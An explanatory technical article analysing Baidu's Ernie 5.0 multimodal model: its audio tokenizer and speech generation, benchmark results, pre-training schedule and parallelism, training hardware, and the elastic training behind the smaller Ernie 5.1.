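| 3 | (0.3, 0.4) | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.05, 0.15) | 0.16 |

The approximation is the sum of the chosen entries, a formula that *HE-NAC* (2026), a paper on another audio codec, gives for any number J of codebooks:

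h ≈ z₁ + z₂ + … + z_J

Here the sum is (5.25, −2.75). Twelve stored vectors can represent 4 · 4 · 4 = 64 different points, and each additional codebook would multiply that number by four. Dropping the last code still leaves a usable approximation, (5, −3). Zeghidour and colleagues used this property to train one codec to work at bitrates from 3 to 18 kilobits per second, by using a random number of codebooks for each training example.

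Baidu has not disclosed how many codes Ernie 5.0 uses per time step or how large its codebooks are. The closest published design is in *LongCat-Next* (2026), by Meituan's LongCat Team. That model predicts text, images and sound as discrete tokens with one backbone of 68.5 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active. It uses 12.5 time steps per second, with eight codes per step.

### What the first code learns

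In plain RVQ, the first code captures whatever reduces the error most. That may have more to do with the speaker's voice than with the words, which makes it a poor starting point for a language model. *SpeechTokenizer* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2023) compared two existing kinds of speech token. Tokens from HuBERT, a model that learned the structure of speech from recordings, matched the text closely but lost much of the speaker's voice. Tokens from the audio codec EnCodec preserved the voice but matched the text much less closely.

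Zhang and colleagues combined the two in one RVQ tokenizer. They trained its first code to imitate HuBERT and let the later codes store the rest. Their training loss compares each of the D numbers in the teacher's vectors with the corresponding number in the student's, over the whole recording:

L = −(1/D) Σ log σ(cos(a_d, s_d))

Here a_d contains the student's values for dimension d at every time step, and s_d contains the teacher's. The loss is lower when the two sequences rise and fall together.

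Baidu used Whisper as the teacher, since the internal vectors of a speech recognition model should contain a lot of information about words. According to the *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report*, Baidu aligned the representation of the first code with the output of Whisper's encoder, but the report gives no formula. Whisper produces more vectors per second than Ernie 5.0 has time steps, so Baidu averaged neighboring vectors. LongCat-Next divides Whisper's rate by four to get 12.5 steps per second, so each of Baidu's targets is presumably an average of four vectors.

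The later codes carry finer acoustic detail, such as timbre (the sound of a particular voice) and prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech). In Chinese, pitch also distinguishes words, such as *mā* ("mother") and *mǎ* ("horse"). Whisper has to tell such words apart to transcribe them, so the first code probably contains some of the melody too.

There is good evidence that this kind of training does little harm to the sound. Listeners rated speech encoded and restored by Zhang and colleagues' tokenizer at 90.6 out of 100, compared with 79.9 for EnCodec and 91.5 for the original recordings. The test gave their tokenizer an advantage, because it had trained on the same audiobook collection that supplied the test recordings. Baidu published no such test of its own tokenizer.

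Mimi, a codec designed for generating speech, also puts meaning into its first code, according to *SpectroStream* (2025). *UniAudio 2.0* (2026) instead describes two separate sets of tokens, one for understanding and one for reconstruction, with eight codebooks each. The model in *Omni-Diffusion* (2026) has a single codebook of 16,384 entries, which gives only 14 bits per time step. That model and the tokenizer in *MOSS-Audio-Tokenizer* (2026) both use 12.5 steps per second, the same rate as Ernie 5.0.

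Meituan's LongCat-Next includes Whisper's encoder in its tokenizer, whereas Baidu used Whisper only as a teacher. While training the tokenizer, Meituan passed the codes through a small frozen language model and trained them to be useful for questions about sound. All eight codes had to carry the meaning together, with no special role for the first.

### One position per time step

When Ernie 5.0 listens, it receives one vector for each time step. Every code level has its own table of embeddings, the learned vectors that represent codes inside the backbone, and the model adds up the entries for the K codes:

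x = E₁(c₁) + E₂(c₂) + … + E_K(c_K)

The sum can keep the levels distinguishable because the vectors are long, so training can store different kinds of information in different directions.

Summing the codes makes the sequence much shorter. Ten seconds of sound take 10 × 12.5 = 125 positions. If the model instead gave each code its own position, with eight codes per step as in LongCat-Next, the same recording would take 1,000. An hour of sound takes 45,000 positions instead of 360,000. The number of attention comparisons falls even more, because each position is compared with all earlier ones. For the ten-second recording, an attention step makes about 7,900 comparisons with 125 positions and about 500,000 with 1,000.

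### Predicting the codes inside the network

Producing sound is harder than taking it in because the model has to choose all the codes for a time step, and each choice depends on the previous ones. Ernie 5.0 chooses them in a single pass through the backbone, using several audio heads placed one after another in the top layers. Baidu calls this method next-codec prediction.

Suppose there are eight codes, with one head in each of the top eight layers. The layers below process the context and produce a hidden state h₁, from which the first head predicts the code for meaning, c₁. The model looks up that code's embedding, e(c₁), and adds it to the hidden state before the next layer:

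h₂ = layer(h₁ + e(c₁))

The second head predicts c₂ from h₂, and so on through all eight codes. The model therefore determines the content of the speech before the finer details of how it sounds. Ten seconds of speech take 125 passes through the backbone, compared with 1,000 if every code had its own position.

The design has a drawback that Baidu does not discuss. The model predicts the first code, which matters most for the content, after fewer layers than any other code. With eight heads in a network of 60 layers, for example, it would choose the first code after layer 53. This may matter little in a deep network, but Baidu has published no comparison with other arrangements. LongCat-Next avoids the problem by running the whole backbone first and then predicting the codes with a small additional Transformer. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* describes a similar extra module in the Talker,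 Alibaba's separate speech network.

During training, Ernie 5.0 adds the embedding of the true code to the hidden state, even if its own prediction was wrong. This method, called teacher forcing, keeps one mistake from affecting the rest of the training example and lets the model train on all time steps at once. As with video, errors can build up when the model has to rely on its own predictions, but Baidu describes no equivalent for sound of the bit flipping it uses for video.

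To control the voice, Baidu inserts a speaker embedding, a vector that represents a speaker's timbre, into the context, so the same sentence can be spoken in different voices. Once the codes are complete, an audio decoder converts them into a waveform. In Qwen3.5-Omni, the Qwen Team replaced speaker embeddings with a prompt that can contain a written description of the voice or codes from a recording, which the team says gives finer control.

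Ernie 5.0's backbone has to finish a pass every 80 milliseconds to keep up with live conversation. Qwen's Talker takes about 15 milliseconds per step when serving one user, and the larger version of Qwen3.5-Omni can theoretically start speaking after 435 milliseconds. Baidu gives neither the time per step nor the delay before speech for Ernie 5.0, which generates speech with a backbone of 2.4 trillion parameters.

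A model that talks also has to keep its speech in step with the text it is speaking, though the two run at different rates. The Qwen Team found that this mismatch caused skipped words, wrong pronunciations and unclear numbers. Its solution limits how far speech can run ahead of the text. If a reply has 10 text tokens and 40 speech tokens, the model can produce at most 12 speech tokens for the first 3 text tokens.

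The LongCat Team's model scored 80.30 on the spoken reasoning questions of ReasoningQA when it wrote each segment of text before speaking it, and 74.95 when it produced text and speech together, which is faster. Baidu does not mention a text draft in its description of audio generation, so it is unclear whether Ernie 5.0 benefits from one.

### How well it recognizes speech

The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words in the correct transcript. For Chinese, testers normally count characters instead of words. The table shows these rates, and lower is better. The last two columns come from the LongCat and Qwen teams' reports on newer models, and the others from Baidu.

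| Test | Ernie 5.0 base | Ernie 5.0 | Qwen3-Omni | Kimi-Audio | Gemini 3 Pro | LongCat-Next | Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISHELL-1 (Chinese) | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 3.04 | 1.47 | – |
| AISHELL-2 (Chinese) | 2.90 | 2.64 | 2.34 | 2.56 | 4.98 | 2.82 | – |
| FLEURS, Chinese | 1.58 | 0.83 | 2.20 | 2.69 | 4.98 | 3.24 | – |
| WenetSpeech, net (Chinese) | 11.57 | 7.27 | 4.69 | 5.37 | 10.94 | 5.98 | 4.30 |
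| WenetSpeech, meeting (Chinese) | 22.85 | 7.36 | 5.89 | 6.28 | 12.08 | 8.19 | 5.84 |
| LibriSpeech, clean (English) | 1.47 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 1.28 | 2.74 | 1.63 | 1.11 |
| LibriSpeech, other (English) | 3.73 | 2.61 | 2.48 | 2.42 | 4.40 | 3.42 | 2.23 |
| FLEURS, English | 4.39 | 3.14 | 2.72 | 4.44 | 3.63 | 5.24 | – |

Ernie 5.0 made the fewest errors of the six systems in Baidu's comparison on three of the eight tests: AISHELL-1, Chinese FLEURS and LibriSpeech clean. On AISHELL-1, it got about one character in 320 wrong. It came fourth on both parts of WenetSpeech, one with recordings from the internet and the other with recordings from meetings. On the internet recordings, it got about one character in 14 wrong, compared with one in 21 for Qwen3-Omni.

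The AISHELL-1 score is probably a poor guide to how well Ernie 5.0 recognizes Chinese speech in general. The model had half the error rate of its best rival on that test but ranked third on AISHELL-2, from the same series. AISHELL-1 has been public since 2017, and training on similar recordings could improve a model's score on it. WenetSpeech is closer to the audio a voice assistant receives.

Ernie 5.0 may be weak on WenetSpeech because it receives speech only as discrete codes, which may lose details that matter in a noisy recording. Both Qwen models use continuous vectors from an audio encoder, and they have the lowest error rates on that test. But the codes cannot explain most of the base model's mistakes. Post-training cut its errors on the meeting recordings by two thirds, so unless Baidu also replaced the tokenizer, the codes must already have contained the information needed to avoid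 those errors. Differences in training data are at least as likely an explanation for the weakness. The Qwen Team trained the encoder of Qwen3.5-Omni on 40 million hours of audio, but Baidu has not disclosed how much it used.

Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, from spring 2026, beats Ernie 5.0 on all four tests that both teams report. Ernie 5.0 beats LongCat-Next, a far smaller model, on seven of eight. The *Hy ASR 3.0 Technical Report* (2026), from November, cites new specialized speech recognizers from Alibaba, StepFun and ByteDance that were not in Baidu's comparison.

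### Sounds other than speech

Ernie 5.0's scores do not show a weakness on non-speech sounds such as traffic, music or footsteps, even though its tokenizer was trained to imitate a speech recognizer. It came first on two tests of recognizing places from their background noise, with 68.09 on TUT2017 and 82.77 on CochlScene. On MMAU, a broader test of audio understanding, it scored 80.40, close to Gemini 3 Pro's 80.80 and above Qwen3-Omni's 77.50. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus later reached 82.2.

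These results suggest that the later codes give the backbone useful information, although the first code may also retain some background sound. Training on labeled scenes probably also matters a lot. GPT-4o Audio scored only 20.74 on TUT2017, and Ernie 5.0's score rose by more than 10 points in post-training. Ernie 5.0 was weaker on VocalSound, a test of human sounds such as coughs and laughter, where it came fifth of six with 90.73.

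### Why some spoken-question scores fell

VoiceBench tests how well a model gives written answers to spoken questions. Most of its parts are spoken versions of existing text tests. Post-training raised Ernie 5.0's scores on some parts and sharply lowered them on two others.

| Test | Ernie 5.0 base | Ernie 5.0 | Qwen3-Omni | GPT-4o Audio | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-QA | 86.44 | 77.58 | 76.90 | 90.10 | 94.39 |
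| CommonEval | 4.39 | 3.74 | 4.54 | 4.37 | 4.68 |
| AlpacaEval | 4.65 | 4.62 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 4.80 |
| IFEval | 71.17 | 72.67 | 77.80 | 66.81 | 87.45 |
| OpenBookQA | 88.35 | 92.97 | 89.70 | 87.90 | 96.26 |
| MMSU | 76.61 | 84.68 | 69.00 | 78.90 | 92.16 |

The finished model lost almost 9 points on SD-QA and 15 percent of its score on CommonEval, where it fell from third to last among the six systems. The ERNIE Team does not explain either drop. Its discussion of VoiceBench mentions MMSU and OpenBookQA, on which the model improved.

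Post-training lowered the error rate on all eight speech recognition tests, so poorer recognition is an unlikely cause. The model probably recognized the words more accurately and still gave worse answers. A general loss of knowledge would not fit the gains on MMSU and OpenBookQA, which test knowledge.

Post-training is a more plausible cause. If Baidu's post-training concentrated on written questions, it could have changed the model's answers in ways that suited speech less well. Alibaba's Qwen Team found that after the first stage of post-training, Qwen3.5-Omni answered spoken questions substantially worse than written ones. The team then had the model answer the written version of each question and trained it to give the same answer to the spoken version.

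The way Baidu tested the models could also explain part of the fall. Baidu gave its base model worked examples on most text benchmarks, but it does not say whether it did so on VoiceBench. If it did, the base model would have had an advantage unrelated to training. Baidu could narrow down the cause by testing both versions on the same questions in writing and in speech.

### How accurately it speaks

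Baidu reports results on one speech generation benchmark, SEED-TTS. A model reads a text aloud, a speech recognizer transcribes the audio, and the error rate measures how far the transcript differs from the text. The scores for LongCat-Next, MiniMax-Speech and Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus come from the LongCat and Qwen teams.

| Model | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice 3 | 0.71 | 1.45 |
| MiniMax-Speech | 0.83 | 1.65 |
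| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 0.99 | 1.26 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 1.07 | 1.39 |
| Ernie 5.0 | 1.35 | 1.54 |
| LongCat-Next | 1.90 | 1.89 |
| Ernie 5.0, base model | 3.41 | 2.44 |

Ernie 5.0 speaks Chinese and English accurately, but in Chinese it makes almost twice as many errors as CosyVoice 3, a specialized speech synthesizer. In English the two are nearly equal. The ERNIE Team notes that it did not optimize the model specifically for speech synthesis, but Qwen3-Omni, which also handles several media, does better in both languages with a far smaller network.

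Ernie 5.0 and LongCat-Next, the two models that predict speech codes from a shared backbone, are both less accurate than the Qwen models, which have a separate Talker. This is weak evidence for the separate design, since the models also differ in data and training, but it does show that a shared backbone has not yet led to higher accuracy.

SEED-TTS error rates do not measure whether a voice sounds natural or resembles the intended speaker, so they provide little evidence of how well the codes for timbre and prosody or the speaker embedding work. A flat, robotic voice could score well if it pronounced every word clearly. Baidu also did not test music or sound effects, so speech is the only kind of audio it has shown Ernie 5.0 can generate well.

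## The pre-training run and the machinery behind it

Baidu trained Ernie 5.0's backbone on text, pictures and sound in one long pre-training run. The ERNIE Team describes in some detail the run's schedule and how the work was divided among processors, but discloses little about the data and nothing about the cost.

### The data

The team organized its data by the model's input and output. A captioned photograph can train the model to describe an image or to generate one from text, depending on which part is the input. The images, video and audio came paired with text or in longer sequences that alternate between text and other media, as in an illustrated manual. The text included web pages, books, papers, code and structured knowledge sources, a term that usually means databases of facts.

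The team removed low-quality and unsafe material with simple rules and trained models. It also deleted duplicates, because a model tends to memorize repeated text, and took measures to keep benchmark questions out of the training data. Those measures don't rule out leaked test questions as an explanation for the suspiciously high scores on AISHELL-1 and VLMsAreBlind, because such filters usually look for copies of the test items and can miss material that merely resembles them. The team does not report how much each step removed.

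The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* puts the pre-training data in the "trillions", but the unit is unclear. The total counts text tokens and multimodal instances together, and an instance could be one captioned photograph or an hour of video. The report does not break the total down by medium or language.

### The schedule

Pre-training had two stages, which differ mainly in context length, the number of tokens in one training sequence.

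| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Context length | 8K tokens | 32K, then 128K |
| Learning rate | rises from 0 to 10⁻⁴ over 2,000 updates, then stays constant | falls from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ |
| Tokens per update | 14 million, growing to 56 million | 56 million |

Training starts with short sequences because they take less compute. A 128K sequence has 16 times as many tokens as an 8K one, but attention requires about 256 times as many comparisons.

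The learning rate determines how far each update moves the parameters. At the start the parameters are random and large steps can derail training, so the team raised the rate gradually. At update s of the warm-up, the rate is

η = 10⁻⁴ · s / 2,000

A constant rate after that has a practical advantage: the team does not have to fix the length of the stage beforehand. In the second stage, the rate follows a cosine curve, for which the standard formula is

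η = 10⁻⁵ + ½ · (10⁻⁴ − 10⁻⁵) · (1 + cos πu)

where u is the completed share of the stage. Halfway through, the rate is 5.5 × 10⁻⁵. Smaller steps toward the end let the parameters settle. The team also slowed the expert-balancing biases and reduced the weight of multi-token prediction in this stage.

The batch, the set of tokens used for one update, grew for a similar reason. Early in training, even a modest sample is enough to estimate which way the parameters should move. Later, the improvements are smaller and chance differences between samples matter more. Quadrupling the batch roughly halves these differences.

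At 56 million tokens per update, each trillion tokens takes about 18,000 updates. Baidu does not say how long either stage lasted, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the training used long sequences.

### Preparing for long sequences from the start

The ERNIE Team set one number for long sequences at the very beginning, the base of the rotary position embedding (RoPE). The base determines how far each pair of numbers in a query or key vector rotates from one position to the next. For vectors of d numbers, pair i rotates by

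θᵢ = B^(−2i/d), with i = 0, 1, …, d/2 − 1

where B is the base. The first pair rotates fastest and helps to tell neighboring tokens apart. The last rotates slowest and carries information about long distances. The original version of RoPE uses a base of 10,000, and Baidu used 1,000,000. The table shows what this does to the slowest pair, assuming d = 128.

| Base | Positions per full turn | Rotation across 8K tokens | Rotation across 128K tokens |
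|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 54,000 | 54° | 867° |
| 1,000,000 | about 5.1 million | 0.6° | 9° |

With the smaller base, even the slowest pair completes more than two rotations within 128K tokens, so its angle cannot distinguish a nearby token from one 54,000 positions away. Developers who start with a small base therefore often raise it, or squeeze the position numbers closer together, before moving to longer sequences. Both methods change angles the model has already learned to use, so it needs extra training to adjust. Baidu avoided this extra training by starting with the large base.

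The team overstates the result by calling the extension "lossless". A pair that turns once every 50,000 positions covers only a sixth of a turn within 8K tokens, so a 128K context still includes angles that were absent from earlier training, and the model has to learn them in the second stage. The team's training recipe includes no comparison with a run that changed the base later.

### Splitting the model across processors

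Training a model takes far more memory than running it. With Adam, a widely used optimizer, a common setup takes 16 bytes per parameter: two for the weight, two for its gradient (the direction in which to change it) and twelve for other values the optimizer stores. For 2.4 trillion parameters, that makes 38.4 terabytes, enough to fill 480 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each before the model processes any tokens. Baidu may have used a different optimizer, but training would still have needed far more memory than one machine has.

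The team combined five ways of dividing the work:

| Method | Ways | What the GPUs divide | What they exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | 4 | the large matrices inside a layer | partial results, several times per layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | 12 | the stack of layers | token vectors, from one stage to the next |
| Expert parallelism | 64 | the experts of each layer | tokens, sent to their experts and back |
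| ZeRO-1 data parallelism | not disclosed | the batch and the optimizer's records | gradients and updated weights, once per update |
| Context parallelism | not disclosed | a single long sequence | keys and values for attention |

*ERNIE 3.0 Titan* (2021) describes a language model that Baidu trained with tensor, pipeline and data parallelism, splitting the optimizer states across devices. Ernie 5.0 also needs expert parallelism for its large pool of experts and context parallelism for sequences of up to 128K tokens.

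Pipeline parallelism wastes time because the last stage has nothing to do until the first tokens reach it. Developers reduce the waste by cutting the batch into small pieces that follow one another through the stages. With p stages and m pieces, the idle share in a standard schedule is

(p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

With 12 stages and 48 pieces, GPUs would be idle 19 percent of the time. Baidu reduces this idle time with "virtual stages": each group of GPUs holds several short runs of layers instead of one long run, so work reaches every group sooner. Two runs per group would cut the idle share in this example to 10 percent but require more communication.

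In ordinary data parallelism, several copies of the model work on different parts of the batch, and each stores a full set of optimizer records. ZeRO-1 divides these records among the copies. In the setup above, a parameter with eight copies takes 4 + 12/8 = 5.5 bytes per copy instead of 16.

The same GPUs can play different roles in different parts of a layer, so multiplying 4 by 12 by 64 to get 3,072 does not reliably give the number of GPUs Baidu used. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a model from the Chinese company StepFun, describes a system that splits attention and the experts in different ways. In such a system, the 64 GPUs in one pipeline stage could form 16 groups of four for attention, with each group taking its own share of the batch, and each GPU could then hold a sixty-fourth of that stage's experts. Ernie 5.0 would then need only 12 × 64 = 768 GPUs for one complete set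 of experts.

Data parallelism can multiply either number. StepFun, for example, trained on 4,096 Nvidia H800 GPUs, though its 8-way pipeline and 8-way expert parallelism multiply to only 64. Baidu's setup also seems to have changed during training, since the ERNIE Team says its strategy "adapts to varying training resources" and calls the published numbers the final configuration.

### When memory runs out

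Even after this division, GPUs sometimes ran out of memory, especially early in training. One cause was Baidu's decision never to drop tokens, made for the sake of the finished model's performance. Many MoE systems keep memory use predictable by limiting how many tokens an expert may process in a batch, and tokens above the limit skip that expert.

In the earlier example, each expert's fair share of a batch is 500 tokens, and the popular expert A receives 800. With a limit 25 percent above the fair share, A would process 625 tokens, and the other 175 would not be processed by A. Without a limit, the GPU that holds A needs memory for all 800 and must keep many of the intermediate results, called activations, until it has computed the gradients. The balancing biases even out such loads only gradually, which fits the team's remark that the trouble was worst at the start.

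The team describes four countermeasures. The first is FP8, a number format that uses one byte per number instead of the usual two. Storing activations in FP8 halves the space they need, but the format is coarse. In a common variant, the largest number is 448 and the smallest positive one is about 0.002. Software therefore divides a set of numbers by a scaling factor before storing them. If a set contains both 1,000 and 0.001, a factor large enough to fit 1,000 makes 0.001 round to zero.

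Giving each small group of numbers its own scaling factor limits the damage from an extreme value to that value's group. *Intern-S1* (2025), a report on another multimodal model, describes using groups of 128 numbers for the inputs of each matrix multiplication. The model's developers kept the vision encoder in a 16-bit format to keep training stable. Baidu says only that it followed its practice from Ernie 4.5 and doesn't specify which parts of Ernie 5.0 stayed at higher precision.

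The second measure moves activations out of GPU memory, presumably into the machine's ordinary memory. Transfers are slow, so Baidu's software keeps track of the activations it could move and moves them only when a request for memory fails. On a batch with even loads, it moves nothing and adds almost no overhead.

The other two deal with fragmentation. A GPU may have 10 gigabytes free but be unable to provide a single 4-gigabyte block, because no gap is larger than 2 gigabytes. Baidu's software splits some large calculations into sub-batches, so that it needs four 1-gigabyte blocks instead. It also defragments memory automatically, using a CUDA feature that makes scattered pieces of physical memory appear to a program as one continuous block.

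These measures make sense for a rule that makes the largest load impossible to predict. The team says the overhead was minimal but publishes no figures for how often memory ran out, how much memory each measure saved or how much time it added.

### Tokenizers on machines of their own

Baidu ran the tokenizers as services on separate machines because text takes almost no work to tokenize, while video has to pass through two vision networks. If each GPU tokenized its own part of the batch, those with text would finish early and wait for those with video. The backbone requests the encoded data over the network, and engineers can add tokenizer machines without changing how they have split the backbone.

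*FlowTrain* (2026) compares training vision-language models with training a language model alone. It measures model FLOPs utilization, the share of the chips' theoretical computing power that goes into the model's own arithmetic. For the vision-language models, utilization was 18.7 percentage points lower with Megatron-LM, a widely used training system from Nvidia, 12.1 points lower with DistTrain and 5.0 points lower with FlowTrain's own decoupled design. Uneven inputs can slow training even when separate encoders are not the cause. The developers of Intern-S1 made their training about twice as fast by balancing sequences of different lengths across GPUs. Baidu's reasoning is therefore sound, although it published no measurement of its own.

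The ERNIE Team describes sending encoded data to the backbone but does not mention sending gradients back. If no gradients were sent back, the networks that interpret pictures stayed fixed while the backbone trained, as the encoders do in the first step of some late-fusion models. That would narrow the meaning of "from scratch" a little further.

### Faster attention with mixed masks

Text and images follow different attention rules, so the attention mask differs from one training example to the next. A mask for 128K tokens has about 17 billion entries when written out in full.

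Baidu's own FlashMask takes advantage of the blocked entries forming continuous stretches. For example, positions before an image token's own grid are blocked from attending to it, and if the model attends only to recent frames, so are positions beyond a certain later frame. FlashMask stores where these stretches begin and end, which takes at most four numbers per token. For 128K tokens, it stores about half a million numbers instead of 17 billion. It can also skip any block of the calculation that the mask rules out completely.

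Baidu reports that FlashMask ran the attention operation up to 200 percent faster than FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool that slows down when masks vary within a batch. Overall training became more than 20 percent faster. Combined with context parallelism, FlashMask performed 80 percent better than Megatron-LM's solution.

The first two figures are consistent. If "200 percent faster" means three times the speed, attention would have had to take up about a quarter of the original training time for the whole run to be 20 percent faster, which is believable. A run of 100 days would shrink to 83. But the comparisons concern Baidu's own software, and the ERNIE Team does not state the sequence lengths, the mix of masks or the hardware. "Up to" also means that the typical gain per operation was smaller.

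### The missing totals and the unnamed chips

The technical report leaves out total computing power, energy use and utilization, as well as the cost and the number of chips. Utilization matters because software alone can change the cost of a run severalfold. *FlowTrain* reports that removing one component of its system cut utilization for its smallest model from 52.1 to 21.6 percent. At the lower rate, the same training would take about 2.4 times as long on the same chips.

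The unnamed chips could have been Nvidia's GPUs, Baidu's own Kunlun P800 or both. The use of CUDA in the report points to Nvidia, and so does the use of DeepEP, a library that DeepSeek wrote for Nvidia GPUs, to exchange tokens between experts.

The references to CUDA and DeepEP do not prove that Baidu trained Ernie 5.0 on Nvidia chips. *Installation on Kunlunxin P800* lists CUDA 11.7 among the software for Baidu's own P800 chip, and Baidu could have adapted DeepEP. Ernie 5.0 was built with PaddlePaddle, Baidu's framework for training neural networks, but that does not settle the question either, because a Baidu quick-start guide explains how to use PaddlePaddle to fine-tune a large Ernie 4.5 model on at least 112 P800 cards. The P800 also supports FP8, according to iFeng's *百度昆仑芯M100首次展出* (2026).

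Baidu had enough of its own chips to try training Ernie 5.0 on them. According to Samaa TV's *China's Baidu says its Kunlun chip cluster can train DeepSeek-like models*, its chief executive, Robin Li, announced a cluster of 30,000 P800s in April 2025 that could train models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Models of that size are several times smaller than Ernie 5.0.

In September 2025 The Information reported, citing four people with direct knowledge, that Baidu was experimenting with the P800 to train new versions of Ernie. The Standard's *Alibaba Baidu begin using own chips to train AI models* repeats this without saying which versions. A summary on Investing.com, *Alibaba and Baidu shift to homegrown chips for AI training*, adds that both companies still used Nvidia chips for their most advanced models. This is the most direct statement about which chips those models used, but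 it should be read with some caution because the summary was partly machine-written.

On the day Baidu previewed Ernie 5.0, its executive vice-president Shen Dou said that a cluster of 5,000 P800 cards had trained a multimodal model. Liu (2025), in *Baidu to Launch Next-Gen AI Chip Next Year, Plans More Powerful M300*, does not name the model, but it was more likely Qianfan-VL, a smaller Baidu model that interprets images, than Ernie 5.0. Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Qianfan-VL*, thank the teams that kept more than 5,000 P800 chips running for its training. Shen also said that Baidu was expanding the cluster to more than 10,000 cards to train larger models, which suggests that it had not yet trained its largest models there.

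Baidu was much more explicit about Ernie 5.1, released in May 2026. Shen said that a cluster built entirely from domestic Kunlun chips had supported the development of the 5.1 series, according to Huanqiu's *Create2026百度AI开发者大会* (2026). Coinlive (2026), a less reliable outlet that cites the Chinese news service Jin10, reports that the cluster finished training an important version of 5.1 and spent 97 percent of its time on effective training. Baidu is eager to advertise its chips, so it would probably have made the same announcement about Ernie 5.0, its 2.4-trillion-parameter flagship, if it could.

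Baidu therefore most likely trained Ernie 5.0's backbone mainly on Nvidia GPUs. The tokenizers ran on separate machines, so they could have used Kunlun chips even if the backbone did not.

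## Elastic training and the smaller Ernie 5.1

Baidu designed the pre-training run to produce more than one model. A network with 2.4 trillion parameters is too large for much of customers' hardware and too expensive for simple tasks, so developers usually also offer smaller versions. They can train each one from scratch or shrink a finished model, either by removing parts of it (pruning) or by training a small model to imitate it (distillation). The ERNIE Team objects that shrinking takes a separate stage of work for every size. The team instead uses elastic training, which trains the large model and smaller models contained in it during the same run. Ernie 5.1, which Baidu released in May 2026, is one of those smaller models.

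### Fewer layers, fewer experts, fewer experts per token

The training software ran the whole Ernie 5.0 network on many training examples. On the rest, it left out part of the network in one or more of three dimensions.

| Dimension | Full version | Reduced version | Stored parameters | Activated parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | all layers, 75% of the time | fewer layers, 25% | fewer | fewer |
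| Width | all experts, 80% | a random subset of the experts, 20% | fewer | about the same |
| Sparsity | the normal top-k, 80% | a lower top-k, 20% | the same | fewer |

A customer with too little memory needs a model with fewer layers or experts. A customer who has enough memory but wants faster answers can lower the top-k, which leaves the stored model unchanged.

Each layer only adds a correction to a token's vector, so if the software skips one, the next layer still receives the vector, just without that correction. Elastic training trains the layers on such input, which the layers of an ordinary model never receive during training.

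Using fewer experts or a lower top-k changes which experts the router can pick. In the earlier example with four experts, the router kept A and B and ranked C third. If B is missing, it keeps A and C. If all four are present but the top-k is 1, it keeps only A.

Training then lowers an average over all these versions of the model:

L = Σ p(c) · L(c)

Here c is a configuration, such as "all layers, half the experts, normal top-k", p(c) is how often the software draws it, and L(c) is the model's loss in that configuration. Because the versions share parameters, an update that improves a small version can improve or worsen the large one.

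If the three draws were independent, which Baidu does not state, the complete network processed

0.75 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 48 percent

of the examples. Baidu's own figures conflict on this point. In the evaluation chapter, the team puts the share of examples with reduced depth at 20 percent instead of 25, which would raise the result to 51 percent. Either way, about half of the examples went through some smaller version. The full model still learned from them, since the layers and experts that took part belong to it too.

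Baidu does not give the smallest number of layers or experts that Ernie 5.0 used during elastic training, or say which layers the software skipped. The choice of layers matters for audio because the heads that predict audio codes are in the top layers, so a sub-model without those layers would lose the heads too.

### Where the idea comes from

In 2019, researchers at MIT applied the idea to image recognition with Once-for-All networks. One trained network contained many smaller ones, so a phone and a server could each run a version that suited it. MatFormer brought this to Transformers in 2023 by nesting feed-forward networks, making the smaller network the first part of the larger one.

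The ERNIE Team names MatFormer, Flextron (2024) and Elastic MoE (2025) as forerunners. Several people who wrote the Elastic MoE paper also worked on Ernie 5.0. The team did not vary the hidden size, but it describes doing so as a possible extension.

Ernie 5.0 drew its subsets of experts at random during training, unlike MatFormer, whose small model is always the same part of the large one and so gets trained as a unit. With 64 experts, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose 32, and training can cover only a tiny fraction of them. Random subsets let Baidu decide later which experts to keep, but the subset it chooses has probably never been trained as a unit.

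### What the small-scale tests found

Baidu tested each dimension separately on a small model with 16 layers, 64 experts and a top-k of 8. The model had 3.2 billion parameters, 454 million of them active, and Baidu trained it on 250 billion tokens. The table shows the loss on data held back from training and the perplexity, which is e^loss if Baidu used natural logarithms for the loss, as is usual. The last column compares each reduced version with the full model.

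| Training | Tested with | Loss | Perplexity | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16 layers | 1.945 | 6.99 | – |
| Elastic depth | 16 layers | 1.941 | 6.97 | – |
| Elastic depth | 12 layers | 2.137 | 8.47 | 22% |
| Ordinary | 64 experts | 1.957 | 7.08 | – |
| Elastic width | 64 experts | 1.964 | 7.13 | – |
| Elastic width | 32 experts | 2.218 | 9.19 | 29% |
| Ordinary | top-k of 8 | 1.945 | 6.99 | – |
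| Elastic sparsity | top-k of 8 | 1.969 | 7.16 | – |
| Elastic sparsity | top-k of 4 | 1.971 | 7.18 | 0.2% |
| Elastic sparsity | top-k of 2 | 2.003 | 7.41 | 3.5% |
| Elastic sparsity | top-k of 1 | 2.175 | 8.80 | 23% |

Lowering the top-k does by far the least damage. At a top-k of 2, the router can still select from all 64 experts for every token, and the token loses only the experts ranked third to eighth. Removing half the experts does more damage. If that half is random, a token loses on average four of its top eight experts, and half the time it loses the top-ranked one.

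The ERNIE Team describes these results too favorably. It calls the losses from reduced width "minor", although reducing width raised perplexity more than any other cut. It also says that performance declines smoothly and predictably as layers are removed, but it reports only one reduced depth, which is not enough to show a smooth decline.

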